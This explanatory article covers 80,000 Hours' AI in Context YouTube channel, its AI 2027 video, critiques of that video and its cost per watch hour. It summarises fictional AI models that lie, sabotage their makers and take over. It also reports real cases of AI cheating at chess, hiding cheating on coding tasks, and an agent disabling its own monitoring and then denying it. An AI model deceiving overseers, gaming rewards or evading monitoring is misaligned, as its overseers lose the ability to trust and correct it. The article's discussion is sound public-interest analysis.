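# AI in Context: 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel and its AI 2027 video

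## Why did 80,000 Hours start making videos about AI?

AI in Context is a YouTube channel about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The careers charity 80,000 Hours launched it in July 2025 with a long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", presented by Aric Floyd. The team expected the video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. It had more than 10 million by May 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), a job advertisement for the video team.

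80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It gives free advice to people who want to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It has its roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and argument. Until 2025 it reached people mainly through long articles, a newsletter, a job board, one-on-one advice and a podcast with very long episodes, started in 2017. In 2024 it counted over 10 million website readers to date, 450,000 newsletter subscribers and more than 4,000 people who had spoken to its advisers. More than 1,000 people had told the charity that they had significantly changed their career plans because of it. It was also the most common way, after personal contact, that people who joined effective altruism had first heard of the movement.

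Philanthropists pay for this work. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists about £45 million in donations by January 2026. Over £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving has donated in every year but one since 2017. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, has given between £1 million and £2 million. With this funding, the channel does not have to rely on advertising or sponsors.

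### Video came before the focus on AGI

80,000 Hours decided to make videos before it settled on AI as its main subject. Its first experiments were two ten-minute explainers, on risks from AI and on catastrophic pandemics, that summarised its "problem profiles", long articles on individual global problems. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, wrote the scripts and ran the production, and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez did the voice-over. The charity bought advertising to find viewers. Staff estimated that an extra hour of a new viewer's attention cost about a hundredth of what it cost to gain by promoting an article, or about a tenth once they included the cost of making the video. A forum reader pointed out that the AI explainer had 1.1 million views but only about 500 likes. The charity answered that the average view still covered well over half of the video.

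In the summer of 2024, 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to start and run a proper video programme. The reasons it gave applicants in *Open position* (2024) were that people spend more and more of their time online watching video, and that many in its target audience learned about things that mattered to them mainly through video. It wanted to reach talented, ambitious and altruistic people aged 18 to 30. The podcast had grown to more than 100,000 listeners, and the charity hoped video could match or surpass it. Targeted advertising had brought the two explainers an hour of viewing for every $0.40 spent.

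What the videos should look like was up to the new hire. The advertisement sketched four possibilities:

- fifteen-minute vlogs in which one host thinks aloud about their own career
- thirty clips a month for TikTok and similar platforms, in the hope that a few would go viral
- more adaptations of the charity's articles, with paid promotion
- ninety-minute video essays on subjects such as a nuclear close call or the history of government bioweapons programmes

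AI is only one of several possible topics in these sketches. The stated purpose was to help the audience find more impactful careers.

### The shift of March 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The charity had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff now thought it plausible that a leading company would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years earlier. They also argued that there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed, and that the charity could help more people do so.

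To support the date, 80,000 Hours cited the views of insiders at AI companies, analyses of how far developers could keep scaling up their systems, and the forecasting site Metaculus. One commenter objected strongly to the use of Metaculus. The site's question has AGI in its title, but an AI could meet its conditions by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge and assembling a complicated model car, among other things, and none of this requires it to stay on a task for days or weeks. Niel Bowerman, the charity's chief executive, conceded that the question was a mediocre proxy. He had included it mainly to show how far opinion had moved. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the forecast was about 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later.

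The charity's four priorities for 2025 were to deepen its understanding of how to make the development of AI go well, communicate why and how people can help reduce the risks, connect its users with jobs in the field, and build an internal culture quick enough to do all this. As part of its communication work, 80,000 Hours planned to use its podcast and video programme to help people understand the main debates about AI and to clear up misconceptions. The older argument for video fitted the new strategy because, if AGI might be five years away, a charity that waits for people to find its long articles will reach many of them too late. By that summer, 80,000 Hours said in *Video Operations Associate/Specialist* (2025) that it wanted video to be "a huge part of our communication".

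80,000 Hours would do much less new work on other causes. Its existing articles and podcast episodes stayed online but got less promotion, and a career guide covering many causes went ahead because the charity already had a book deal. But it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it set a higher bar for listing jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate on its job board. Rodriguez told readers that about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes in 2024 had dealt with AI, and that the share would rise to roughly 80% over the next two years. Biosecurity and nuclear risk stayed partly in scope because staff now judged work by how much it would help AI go better, and a piece on pandemics could do that.

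### The objections

Many of the critics on the forum agreed with 80,000 Hours about AI but disagreed that this particular organisation should narrow its focus. One commenter, zdgroff, who worked on AI full-time, wrote under the announcement that there was too much uncertainty about the top cause for central organisations to bet on a single one. He cited a survey in which about 30% of self-identified effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their own top cause. Another commenter, Rockwell, thought the new direction was valuable but wanted it to happen elsewhere, under a separate name. She thought smaller projects could not, in the short term, replace an advice service that covered many causes and had thirteen years of refinement and public trust behind it.

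An organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago said that his group had always sent students to 80,000 Hours for career advice at the end of its introductory course, but would now probably stop. Nick Laing, another commenter, found the announcement tone-deaf towards people who work on other causes, and Bowerman apologised for not having done more to soften the news. But another reader thought it far better for the charity to state its view openly than to give "the mere appearance of openness" to all causes.

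Arden Koehler, who ran the website, granted that the change might shrink the charity's audience. She hoped to make up for the loss by attracting new people, such as older people who would respond more to urgency than to the charity's earlier message. Asked about a separate organisation or site, she replied that building one would take a lot of work when the matter was urgent, and that a charity with no prior loyalty to any cause ought to tell its existing readers which problem it thinks most pressing. Bowerman and his colleagues also said that people with different priorities could turn to Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers for advice, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism could serve the movement as a whole.

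In hindsight, Rockwell's side had the stronger argument about speed. It takes years to build an audience that trusts an adviser on every cause, but 80,000 Hours built an audience for AI from nothing in a few months, under a new name, AI in Context. Nobody in the thread could have counted on that in March, though, and a popular video channel does not replace a careers website.

A commenter, Håkon, asked whether focusing entirely on AI might damage the charity's credibility for years if the technology levelled off at a point that was impressive but not transformative. Koehler accepted the risk. She wrote that slow progress would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world, and that she would still be glad to have stated her view when she held it, even though it was uncertain. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined from the Centre for Effective Altruism and had no part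 in the decision, gave a similar answer. She said many of them would have to admit they had been wrong, but she did not want to hide what they believed to protect their reputation. Another reader asked why people worried only about being wrong, when an organisation that correctly identified the biggest issue of the age would gain standing from it.

The charity's weakest answer was about how it would decide to change course. It promised to look for signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about the path of AI, but it named no threshold and said its bar for changing course would be fairly high. A forum user, untanglerfish, asked it to commit publicly in advance to returning to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Later events partly support this worry. Until January 2026, the charity's web page on the strategy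 referred to AGI by 2030. The revised version of 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) refers to AGI within the next decade, and a note explains that staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance. Keeping the strategy despite the later forecast is defensible, since AGI in 2033 would still leave little time to prepare, but nobody outside the charity can tell how late the forecast would have to be to change its mind.

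A few critics objected from the opposite direction. Geoffrey Miller argued that there is no credible way for the transition to AGI to "go well", and that the charity should campaign to stop it. Koehler disagreed with the premise and thought a global halt unlikely, given the technology's commercial appeal, though she counted research on how a pause might work as part of the new focus.

### From strategy to channel

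At the time of the announcement, Bowerman told forum readers that the video programme was new, that its strategy was still taking shape, and that he expected it to focus on topics relevant to AGI. Messinger became Head of Video, and on 15 April 2025 she advertised for freelance editors of short videos. The role was open to people who had never edited before, because the plan was to move fast, make a lot of videos and see what worked. She wanted drafts back within 24 to 48 hours. The film that made the channel well known was produced more slowly and at greater expense.

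*What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, a list of AI safety video projects, lists the team as two full-time people, Messinger and Floyd, plus contractors. Floyd, a former actor, became the host, and he knew the subject well enough to have his own opinions about it. Brooks, who came from film and had worked on the earlier explainers, returned as project manager, producer and editor of the first long video. The explainers and the filmed version of the podcast remained separate from the new programme.

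AI in Context launched on 9 July 2025, along with Instagram and TikTok accounts. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Messinger and Floyd promised long and short videos about the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and about what people can do. They wanted to reach thoughtful people who had been following AI loosely, often since ChatGPT came out, and had not made up their minds. They wanted to offer these viewers a better framework than existing ones, such as the views that AI is all hype or that companies should build it as fast as possible. They opened with AI 2027, a published scenario of how AI might escape human control within a few years, because a story can keep the attention of viewers who have no reason yet to trust the people telling it.

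The video was meant to convey four points: that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is plausible; that it might come soon; that it might determine much of how the coming years and decades play out; and that it is not on track to go well. None of these points is about careers, although in 2024 the charity had wanted videos to help a select group of young people choose their work. Floyd now uses the line "AI is now everyone's problem" to introduce the channel on the 80,000 Hours video page.

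## What does the AI 2027 video tell viewers, and do the criticisms hold?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027, according to the video's description as reproduced on Video Highlight's page *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that he founded after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though refusing put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Lifland is a forecaster with an unusually good record.

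AI 2027 reads like a history of things that have not happened yet. Month by month, it follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for the leading American AI developers. It is also meant as a forecast. A summary from its website, reposted by a forum user named Manuel, calls it a "best guess" based on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. One author explains in the video that the team wrote the main story by asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next. They also wrote a second, more hopeful ending, which branches off at a single decision.

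### From chatbots to Agent-4

Floyd starts with reasons to trust Kokotajlo. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published with a later podcast episode, he tells viewers that in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted the rise of chatbots, $100 million training runs, controls on chip exports, and models that reason step by step. Floyd calls him "very early and very right". That is mostly fair. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) mentions a few misses, such as the timing of the export controls, which Kokotajlo expected in mid-2024 but the US imposed in late 2022. Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, also reviewed the forecasts and found them "frighteningly accurate". However, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay stopped at 2026, so its success is weaker evidence for the later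 and stranger parts of AI 2027.

Floyd then describes the state of AI in summer 2025. Companies were mostly selling "tool AI", narrow products that help people with particular jobs. AGI would be more like a worker anyone could hire. Developers usually try to build it by putting more and more data and computing power into the transformer, the basic software design they have used since 2017. Few companies can try this, because it takes about a tenth of the world's most advanced chips.

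The story begins just under four minutes in. OpenBrain builds Agent-1 mainly to speed up AI research, and by 2026 the model has made that research 50% faster. The company keeps its best models to itself, so the public knows little of what is going on. Each model helps to build a better one, and Floyd compares this feedback loop to March 2020, when COVID-19 infections doubled about every three days. He describes three further models before the story reaches its turning point:

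| Model | Date in the story | Abilities | Relation to its makers' goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Never stops learning; might be able to copy itself to other servers and hide there | Mostly shares them, but flatters people |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Codes better than any human; 200,000 copies equal 50,000 top engineers working at 30 times normal speed | Has other goals and lies to get rewards, but does not see people as enemies |
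| Agent-4 | About September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research; 300,000 copies make a year's progress in a week | Knows that its goals differ from people's and deceives them deliberately |

Meanwhile, a cheap version of Agent-1 replaces many office workers. The stock market soars and Americans protest. China starts to nationalise its AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2's weights, the files of numbers that let anyone run the model. The US responds with a cyberattack that does little damage. White House officials know how unpopular AI has become, but they think they will lose to China if they stop.

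Floyd pauses the story to explain how a model could become misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a model by rewarding good performance rather than writing its goals into it. It may therefore learn a slightly different goal from the one they wanted, or behave well only to pass their tests, like a job applicant who claims to love the company but just wants the salary. Floyd considers this one of the most grounded parts of the story. AI systems had already hacked a computer to win at chess, and had learned to hide their cheating on coding tasks when developers tried to correct it. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team sees less lying in its data on Agent-3, but because the model no longer thinks in English, the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

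### Two endings and a request

OpenBrain's researchers find evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of ten executives and officials must decide whether to stop using the model, with China only two months behind. Floyd asks viewers to pause and think about how they would vote.

In the first ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with the sole goal of making the world safe for the two systems. Agent-5 persuades the committee to give it more autonomy and makes the government and the army dependent on it. It then conspires with its Chinese counterpart to escalate the arms race so that people give them both more power. The two systems later negotiate a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. Consensus-1 takes over the Earth's resources for its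 own purposes, and humanity dies out because people are in the way, not because Consensus-1 hates them.

In the second ending, the same committee votes six to four to slow down. Outside researchers help prove that Agent-4 has sabotaged OpenBrain's work, and the company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models. It then builds a new series that reasons only in English, so people can check its reasoning. The president merges the American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain half of the world's computing power for AI. By 2028 the company has Safer-4, which is much smarter than any human and shares human goals. Safer-4 helps the US negotiate a real treaty with China. Disease and poverty decline, but ten people control Safer-4.

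Floyd thinks events are very unlikely to follow the scenario exactly, but that the main forces in it are already visible. He then plays clips of people who disagree with it. One calls the good ending a fantasy because the researchers solve alignment so easily, and another thinks the public would not accept either ending. A third has heard for 12 to 15 years that AGI is just around the corner, and expects it to take at least another decade and probably much more. Others expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take longer than it does in the scenario. Floyd replies that none of them doubts that "we're headed for a wild future", and that they disagree only about how soon it will come.

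Floyd concludes that AGI could come soon, that the world will not be ready for it by default, and that it will affect jobs, geopolitics and who holds power. Even the good ending scares him because so few people are in charge. An interviewee proposes that companies be barred from building superintelligence until they can make it safe and democratically accountable, and that governments demand transparency in the meantime. Floyd himself only asks viewers to learn more, talk to friends and family, and be ready to act when they have something to offer. The video's description has more concrete suggestions, such as a two-hour course, the 80,000 Hours job board and a tool for writing to American or British representatives in 60 seconds. The makers later added an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

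### What the makers left out

The video softens the written scenario's account of how people die. Floyd says there is "no sudden apocalypse", but in the written scenario Consensus-1 secretly spreads biological weapons in 2030 and kills most people within hours. The second ending is also less happy than it may look. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander describes rule by a small group of tech oligarchs and officials as "technofeudalism". In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called the last-minute slowdown a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for. Floyd conveys Alexander's point, but viewers could easily take the slowdown for the authors' advice.

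A more serious omission concerns speed. Floyd tells viewers that progress depends on huge numbers of chips, then describes a feedback loop in which AI researchers multiply and progress takes off. This leaves unclear why a shortage of chips would not stop the loop. The authors' answer, which Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, is that smarter researchers find ways to get more from the same chips, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. The whole timetable from Agent-3 onwards depends on this answer, but Floyd only gives an example of such an improvement and never raises the objection.

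He also leaves out that the authors had already moved their dates. When they published AI 2027 in April 2025, Alexander answered "Sort of no" when asked whether they really expected things to go this fast, and the podcast version of his post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By July, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, to 2028. The video's description links to that change and to a May update of the forecasting model, but the video itself mentions neither. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an autumn 2025 interview, gives his median for AGI as 2029, with an 80–90% chance that it arrives within ten years.

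In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That date is a policy goal, not the group's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive if nobody intervenes. When Kokotajlo discussed the proposal, known as Plan A, with Lawfare in August, he had already changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt it.

### Does a story need less trust?

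Messinger and Floyd thought their story would require less trust from viewers than a video on why AI might threaten humanity's existence. A forum reader had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust in the presenter than an abstract model does if the presenter states its assumptions and the alternatives.

They are talking about different kinds of trust. People will watch a story told by a stranger, as they do with films, and the size of the audience supports the makers on this point. But viewers need more trust to believe the story, because they can look for flaws in the reasoning about how training goes wrong but can't check whether a superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027. Floyd therefore has to rely on other people's credibility, which is why he begins with Kokotajlo's record and quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on why superintelligence is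 not science fiction. In the forum post *beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a critic of AI 2027 warns that people can use the same narrative to justify opposite conclusions. Floyd partly addresses this worry by telling viewers that the scenario is "not prophecy", but only after more than 26 minutes. In his introduction, he tells them that the report "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless people make different choices.

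### The reception, and Reardon's critique

In her December 2025 forum retrospective on the channel's first two long videos, Messinger reports that 97.3% of the likes and dislikes on the AI 2027 video were likes (80,000 Hours, 2025). She also reports good feedback from Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned about the dangers of AI. A former producer at Veritasium, a large science channel, praised Floyd's presenting. Two members of the chat group at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, said the video was the one thing they would recommend to a friend about AI risk. This is good evidence that the video is well made and that people who already worry about AI think it represents them well. It is weaker evidence about doubters, who may stop watching without rating it.

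Matt Reardon's critique, as Messinger summarises it, is mostly that the video makes no argument. He thought the channel did better with its second long video, about xAI's chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Taken literally, his complaint is wrong, because Floyd gives a real argument for expecting misalignment, with causes and present-day examples, and another for why companies and countries that fear losing a race will cut corners. But the explanations are short. By the chapter times in the description, the four sidebars last just under five minutes in total, out of about twenty-two and a half minutes of story. Reardon's complaint does hold for the claim on which everything else depends, that AGI needs no "grand discovery", which Floyd mostly asserts. He shows that more computing power has produced better models, but not that this will continue until AGI.

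### The missing caveats

A longer forum comment lists caveats that the commenter thinks any discussion of AI 2027 should state up front. The first is that the scenario depends on its authors' subjective guesses, so viewers who do not share their intuitions have no particular reason to accept the conclusion. In the video, one of the authors does explain that they wrote down whatever seemed most plausible. But Floyd introduces the result as a "thoroughly researched report", and many viewers will probably assume it is closer to a calculation.

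The second caveat is about the model behind the dates. Critics claim that the modelling choices largely fix the result, whatever data is used. For example, if the length of tasks AI can do next doubles in five months, and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, then all future doublings together take at most 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The model will therefore reach any level of ability within about four years, even if today's systems are far weaker than the modeller thought. The video doesn't mention the model or this dispute. Another forum reader replied to such a critique that the policy concerns are the same whether AI automates research in 2026 or 2033. This reply defends the video's broader message well, but it doesn't support the line "we have less time than you think".

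The commenter also objects that AI 2027 relies heavily on a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The graph shows growth over time in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The commenter cites Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who consider it misguided to use the graph to predict what future AI can do, and Nathan Witkin, who finds too many errors in METR's method. Floyd never mentions the graph, so he does not oversell it, but viewers do not learn where much of the case for the dates comes from. The commenter goes too far in suggesting that the whole scenario loses its credibility if the graph does. An error in the graph would change the dates but not the account of how training produces misaligned models.

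The strongest of the four complaints is that the video understates disagreement among experts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. In a late 2023 survey, the median forecasts for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than the scenario. The commenter adds that the Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton reject the AI safety community's view of the danger. Floyd does include a sceptic about the dates. But when he says that his experts disagree only about timing, he is describing a handful of people the makers selected, and viewers will naturally think he means the whole field. Nobody in the clips argues that AGI would be fairly safe, or that current methods won't lead to it. The 76% is less damaging than it sounds, since people who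 call something unlikely may still give it a 10% or 20% chance, which would be alarming enough in this case. A sentence or two about these surveys would have fixed the problem.

### China, alarm and speculation

According to Messinger, YouTube commenters complained that the video sets the US against China, is alarmist, is too speculative, and overestimates language models, which some called mere "prediction tools".

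On China, Floyd says the story is about how competition works when so much is at stake, not about any country being evil. He also shows the American company making the disastrous choice. Still, the Chinese in the story mostly steal and catch up, and in the hopeful ending the American AI is aligned and the Chinese one is not. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at the companies expect such theft, and that the companies avoid stricter protection because it would slow them down, though he admitted that nobody had surveyed them. The better objection is that Floyd gives viewers only two options, to race or to slow down and risk China taking the lead. The governments could also agree to slow down together before any crisis, but in the story they make peace only once superhuman AIs are there to negotiate it.

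Whether the video is alarmist depends on whether its claims are true, not on how frightening its tone is. Reports of its effect on viewers are mixed. One forum reader felt dread and a sense that nothing could be done. Another, who had avoided AI 2027 to protect their mental health, found that Floyd's manner helped them get through it. A third showed the video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. That last report is one person's account of a few people, but a count of likes would miss viewers like them.

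The complaint about speculation is now much weaker for the first part of the story. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research by 50% in 2026, and the public sees only the weaker models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This figure measures something different from the scenario's, but it also suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. Axios reported that month, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. "Prediction tools" is also a poor description of systems that have solved what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!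 And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

The later part of the story is still speculation. Its superhuman coder is not due until March 2027, and the takeover comes after that. There is already some evidence of AI deception. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought the cause might be a harmless excess of persistence, which would be much less serious than Agent-4's plan to design its own successor.

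## How many people did the videos reach, and at what cost?

On the third day after the AI 2027 video's release, a forum reader noted that it had 178,000 views, already more than three times the top of the range the team had expected. It had over 6 million when the channel's second long video came out about three months later, and 8.9 million in late December 2025. On 10 March 2026, Messinger and Floyd wrote in *New Video* that it had recently passed 10 million. The latest public count, from the charity's May 2026 job advertisement, is "more than 10 million".

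The video kept gaining views, but more slowly over time. Calculations that forum users made in September 2025 imply about 4.5 million views by then. On that estimate, the video averaged roughly 70,000 views a day in its first two months, 42,000 for the rest of 2025 and 15,000 in early 2026. Messinger thought in December that views had tailed off, but the video gained about 1.1 million more in the next eleven weeks.

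These counts don't show how many people the videos reached, because one person can account for several views and a whole class can watch on one screen. YouTube also reports how long people watch, which is more useful for working out what the charity got for its money.

### The team's figures

Most of the public information comes from Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. She mainly uses watch hours (also called engagement hours), the total hours all viewers spent watching. She covers the AI 2027 video and the MechaHitler video, nicknamed after what Grok called itself while praising Hitler. She dates the view counts to December 2024, but this must be a slip for December 2025, as the channel did not exist until July 2025.

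| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Average view duration (share of the video) | 29% | 35% |
| Direct cost | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
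| Published cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Staff time makes up about two thirds of each total. Messinger estimates that the AI 2027 video took about 450 hours and assumes the same for the MechaHitler video, without asking her colleagues again. Total cost exceeds direct cost by $110,000 in both cases, so she must have valued staff time at roughly $244 an hour. The direct costs rose because the team hired a crew and studio in the San Francisco Bay Area, travelled there and spent more on props.

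The figures for the AI 2027 video are consistent with each other. Dividing $160,000 by 1.4 million hours gives about $0.11 an hour. Dividing 1.4 million hours by 8.9 million views gives about nine and a half minutes a view, or 29% of the video's running time of a little over half an hour.

The figures for the MechaHitler video are inconsistent. Dividing $174,000 by 419,000 hours gives about $0.42 per hour, not $0.39. The discrepancy in time per view is larger. Dividing 419,000 hours by 2.7 million views gives 9.3 minutes, but the team was aiming for a running time of 35 to 40 minutes, and viewers who watched 35% of that would average 12 to 14 minutes. A forum reader used the percentage to calculate an average of 13.5 minutes. If that is right, the video had about 608,000 watch hours and cost $0.29 per hour. Messinger may have taken the watch hours from an earlier date than the views. She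 warns that she drafted parts of the post with language models and that some mistakes may remain.

An hour of viewing cost between two and a half and four times as much for the MechaHitler video as for the AI 2027 video. After the first video, Messinger wrote that nobody could forecast the channel's success from one big hit, and that the next video would probably do much less well. Together, the two videos cost $334,000 for about 1.8 million hours of viewing, or $0.18 an hour. That is a better guide to what an hour of viewing might cost for the next video than the AI 2027 video's $0.11.

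Both prices compare well with that of the charity's earlier explainers, for which targeted advertising had brought an hour of viewing for every $0.40 spent. That $0.40 excluded the cost of making the explainers, whereas the figures for the two long videos include everything. Even at $0.42 per hour of viewing, the MechaHitler video cost about as much in total as the charity had once paid for advertising alone.

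It is harder to judge whether an average view duration of 29% is good. Messinger asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and got a figure of 40–50% as solid for long videos. She thought this seemed much too high, and pointed to averages of 23.3% for the charity's AI explainer and 34.8% for its biosecurity explainer. The charity had once told a forum reader that viewers watched well over half of the AI explainer on average, and she does not explain the difference. The reader who worked out the minutes argued that long videos naturally lose more of their viewers, and that holding a stranger's attention for ten minutes or more is impressive.

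The average watch time also doesn't show how long individual viewers watched. It would be the same if 29% of viewers finished the AI 2027 video and the rest left immediately as it would be if everyone left after ten minutes. If everyone left after ten minutes, nobody would have reached Floyd's late caveat that the scenario is "not prophecy". YouTube shows creators how many viewers remain at each point in a video, but the team has not published this data.

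### What is an hour of watching worth?

Messinger compares an hour of watching with an hour of reading on the 80,000 Hours website. Viewers are much less likely to belong to the charity's target audience, and they are probably less engaged, since watching is more passive than reading. But most of them would never have found 80,000 Hours otherwise. She concludes that an hour of watching might reasonably be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading.

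The videos' value for money depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies. If an hour of watching does one third as much good as an hour of reading, the AI 2027 video did as much good as about 467,000 hours of reading, at $0.33 each. If it does one three-hundredth as much, the video did as much good as about 4,700 hours of reading, at $33 each. The MechaHitler video cost $0.42 per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour of reading cost between about $1.25 and $125.

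Messinger thinks that even at the lowest value, the cost is towards the lower end of what the charity considers worthwhile. She does not publish the other programmes' costs, so outsiders cannot check this, but the charity's earlier estimates allow a rough test. Its staff once estimated that gaining an hour of attention cost about a hundred times as much by promoting an article as by advertising a video. If they had the same $0.40 in mind, an hour of reading cost about $40 to gain. On the most pessimistic assumption, the AI 2027 video would then be only just worth its cost, and the MechaHitler video would not be worth its cost. At a value of one hundredth, an equivalent hour would cost $11 for the AI 2027 video, which is clearly worthwhile, and about $42 for the MechaHitler video, which is roughly break-even.

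### A comparison with other channels

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put AI in Context and its rivals on one scale. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including AI safety videos, and Abramovitch makes grants through it. They wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, which is to publish estimates that donors can examine and change. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, a minute watched, weighted for who is watching and what they are told:

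quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divide the result by the money spent, after subtracting what a channel earns from advertising and sponsors. The three weights are:

- **Qa, quality of audience.** A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. People with more influence or resources, or at a turning point in their careers, count for more. Most audiences should fall between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
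- **Qf, fidelity of message.** This measures how important the message is and how well it comes across. The standard is the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. If you would give up four minutes of another video for one minute of his, the other video scores a quarter.
- **Qm, alignment of message.** This runs from −1, for the opposite of what the evaluator wants people to hear, to 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants them to hear.

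The AI 2027 video's December figures put its watch time at 1.4 million hours, or 84 million minutes. The video cost $160,000, so that is about 525 minutes per dollar before any quality adjustment. Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen had expected many cheap videos to be the best value, but AI in Context scored well despite spending over $100,000 on one video, when others typically spent $10,000 to $20,000. Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the results as views per dollar. AI in Context came second of ten with 36, well behind a TikTok account with 217 and just ahead of the YouTube channel AI Species with 35.

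For comparison, the two men worked out what it would cost to buy attention. Someone who paid people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would get 10 minutes per dollar. YouTube advertising costs about $0.03 for a 15-second view, or 8 minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people, which is also about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American viewer counts three times as much as the average person.

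These comparisons make the channels look better than they should. 80,000 Hours paid $0.40 an hour to advertise its explainers, which comes to 150 minutes per dollar, nearly twenty times the YouTube figure. The charity was paying to show a ten-minute video to people who might keep watching, which is a far better way to buy attention than paying for 15-second slots. The AI 2027 video did about three and a half times better than those ads, compared with about sixty times better than the YouTube figure.

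The comparison also puts the cost of the AI 2027 video at $126,000, not $160,000. Floyd had told Abramovitch that the charity spent $50,750 directly and about $75,200 on staff time. The direct costs match Messinger's, so the whole gap comes from how the two calculations value the same people's work. Messinger says only that her total involves some assumptions. At $126,000, the video cost $0.09 per watch hour.

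### Trazzi's objections

Michaël Trazzi, who runs the YouTube channel The Inside View and the TikTok account that Dickens ranked first, replied the next day. Abramovitch and Chen had given his TikTok clips 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He said they had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 of work when he had done four weeks at $2,000. His corrections raised the score to 389.

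Abramovitch refused to change the cost and even thought it should be higher, at $26,000. Trazzi had made clips for about 13 weeks, some of them unpaid, and Abramovitch counted everyone's unpaid time because creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves. He was right to do so, and Trazzi let him use the figure. Trazzi's estimate of the viewing time, 4.15 million minutes, was also right, and it gives 160 unweighted minutes per dollar even at a cost of $26,000.

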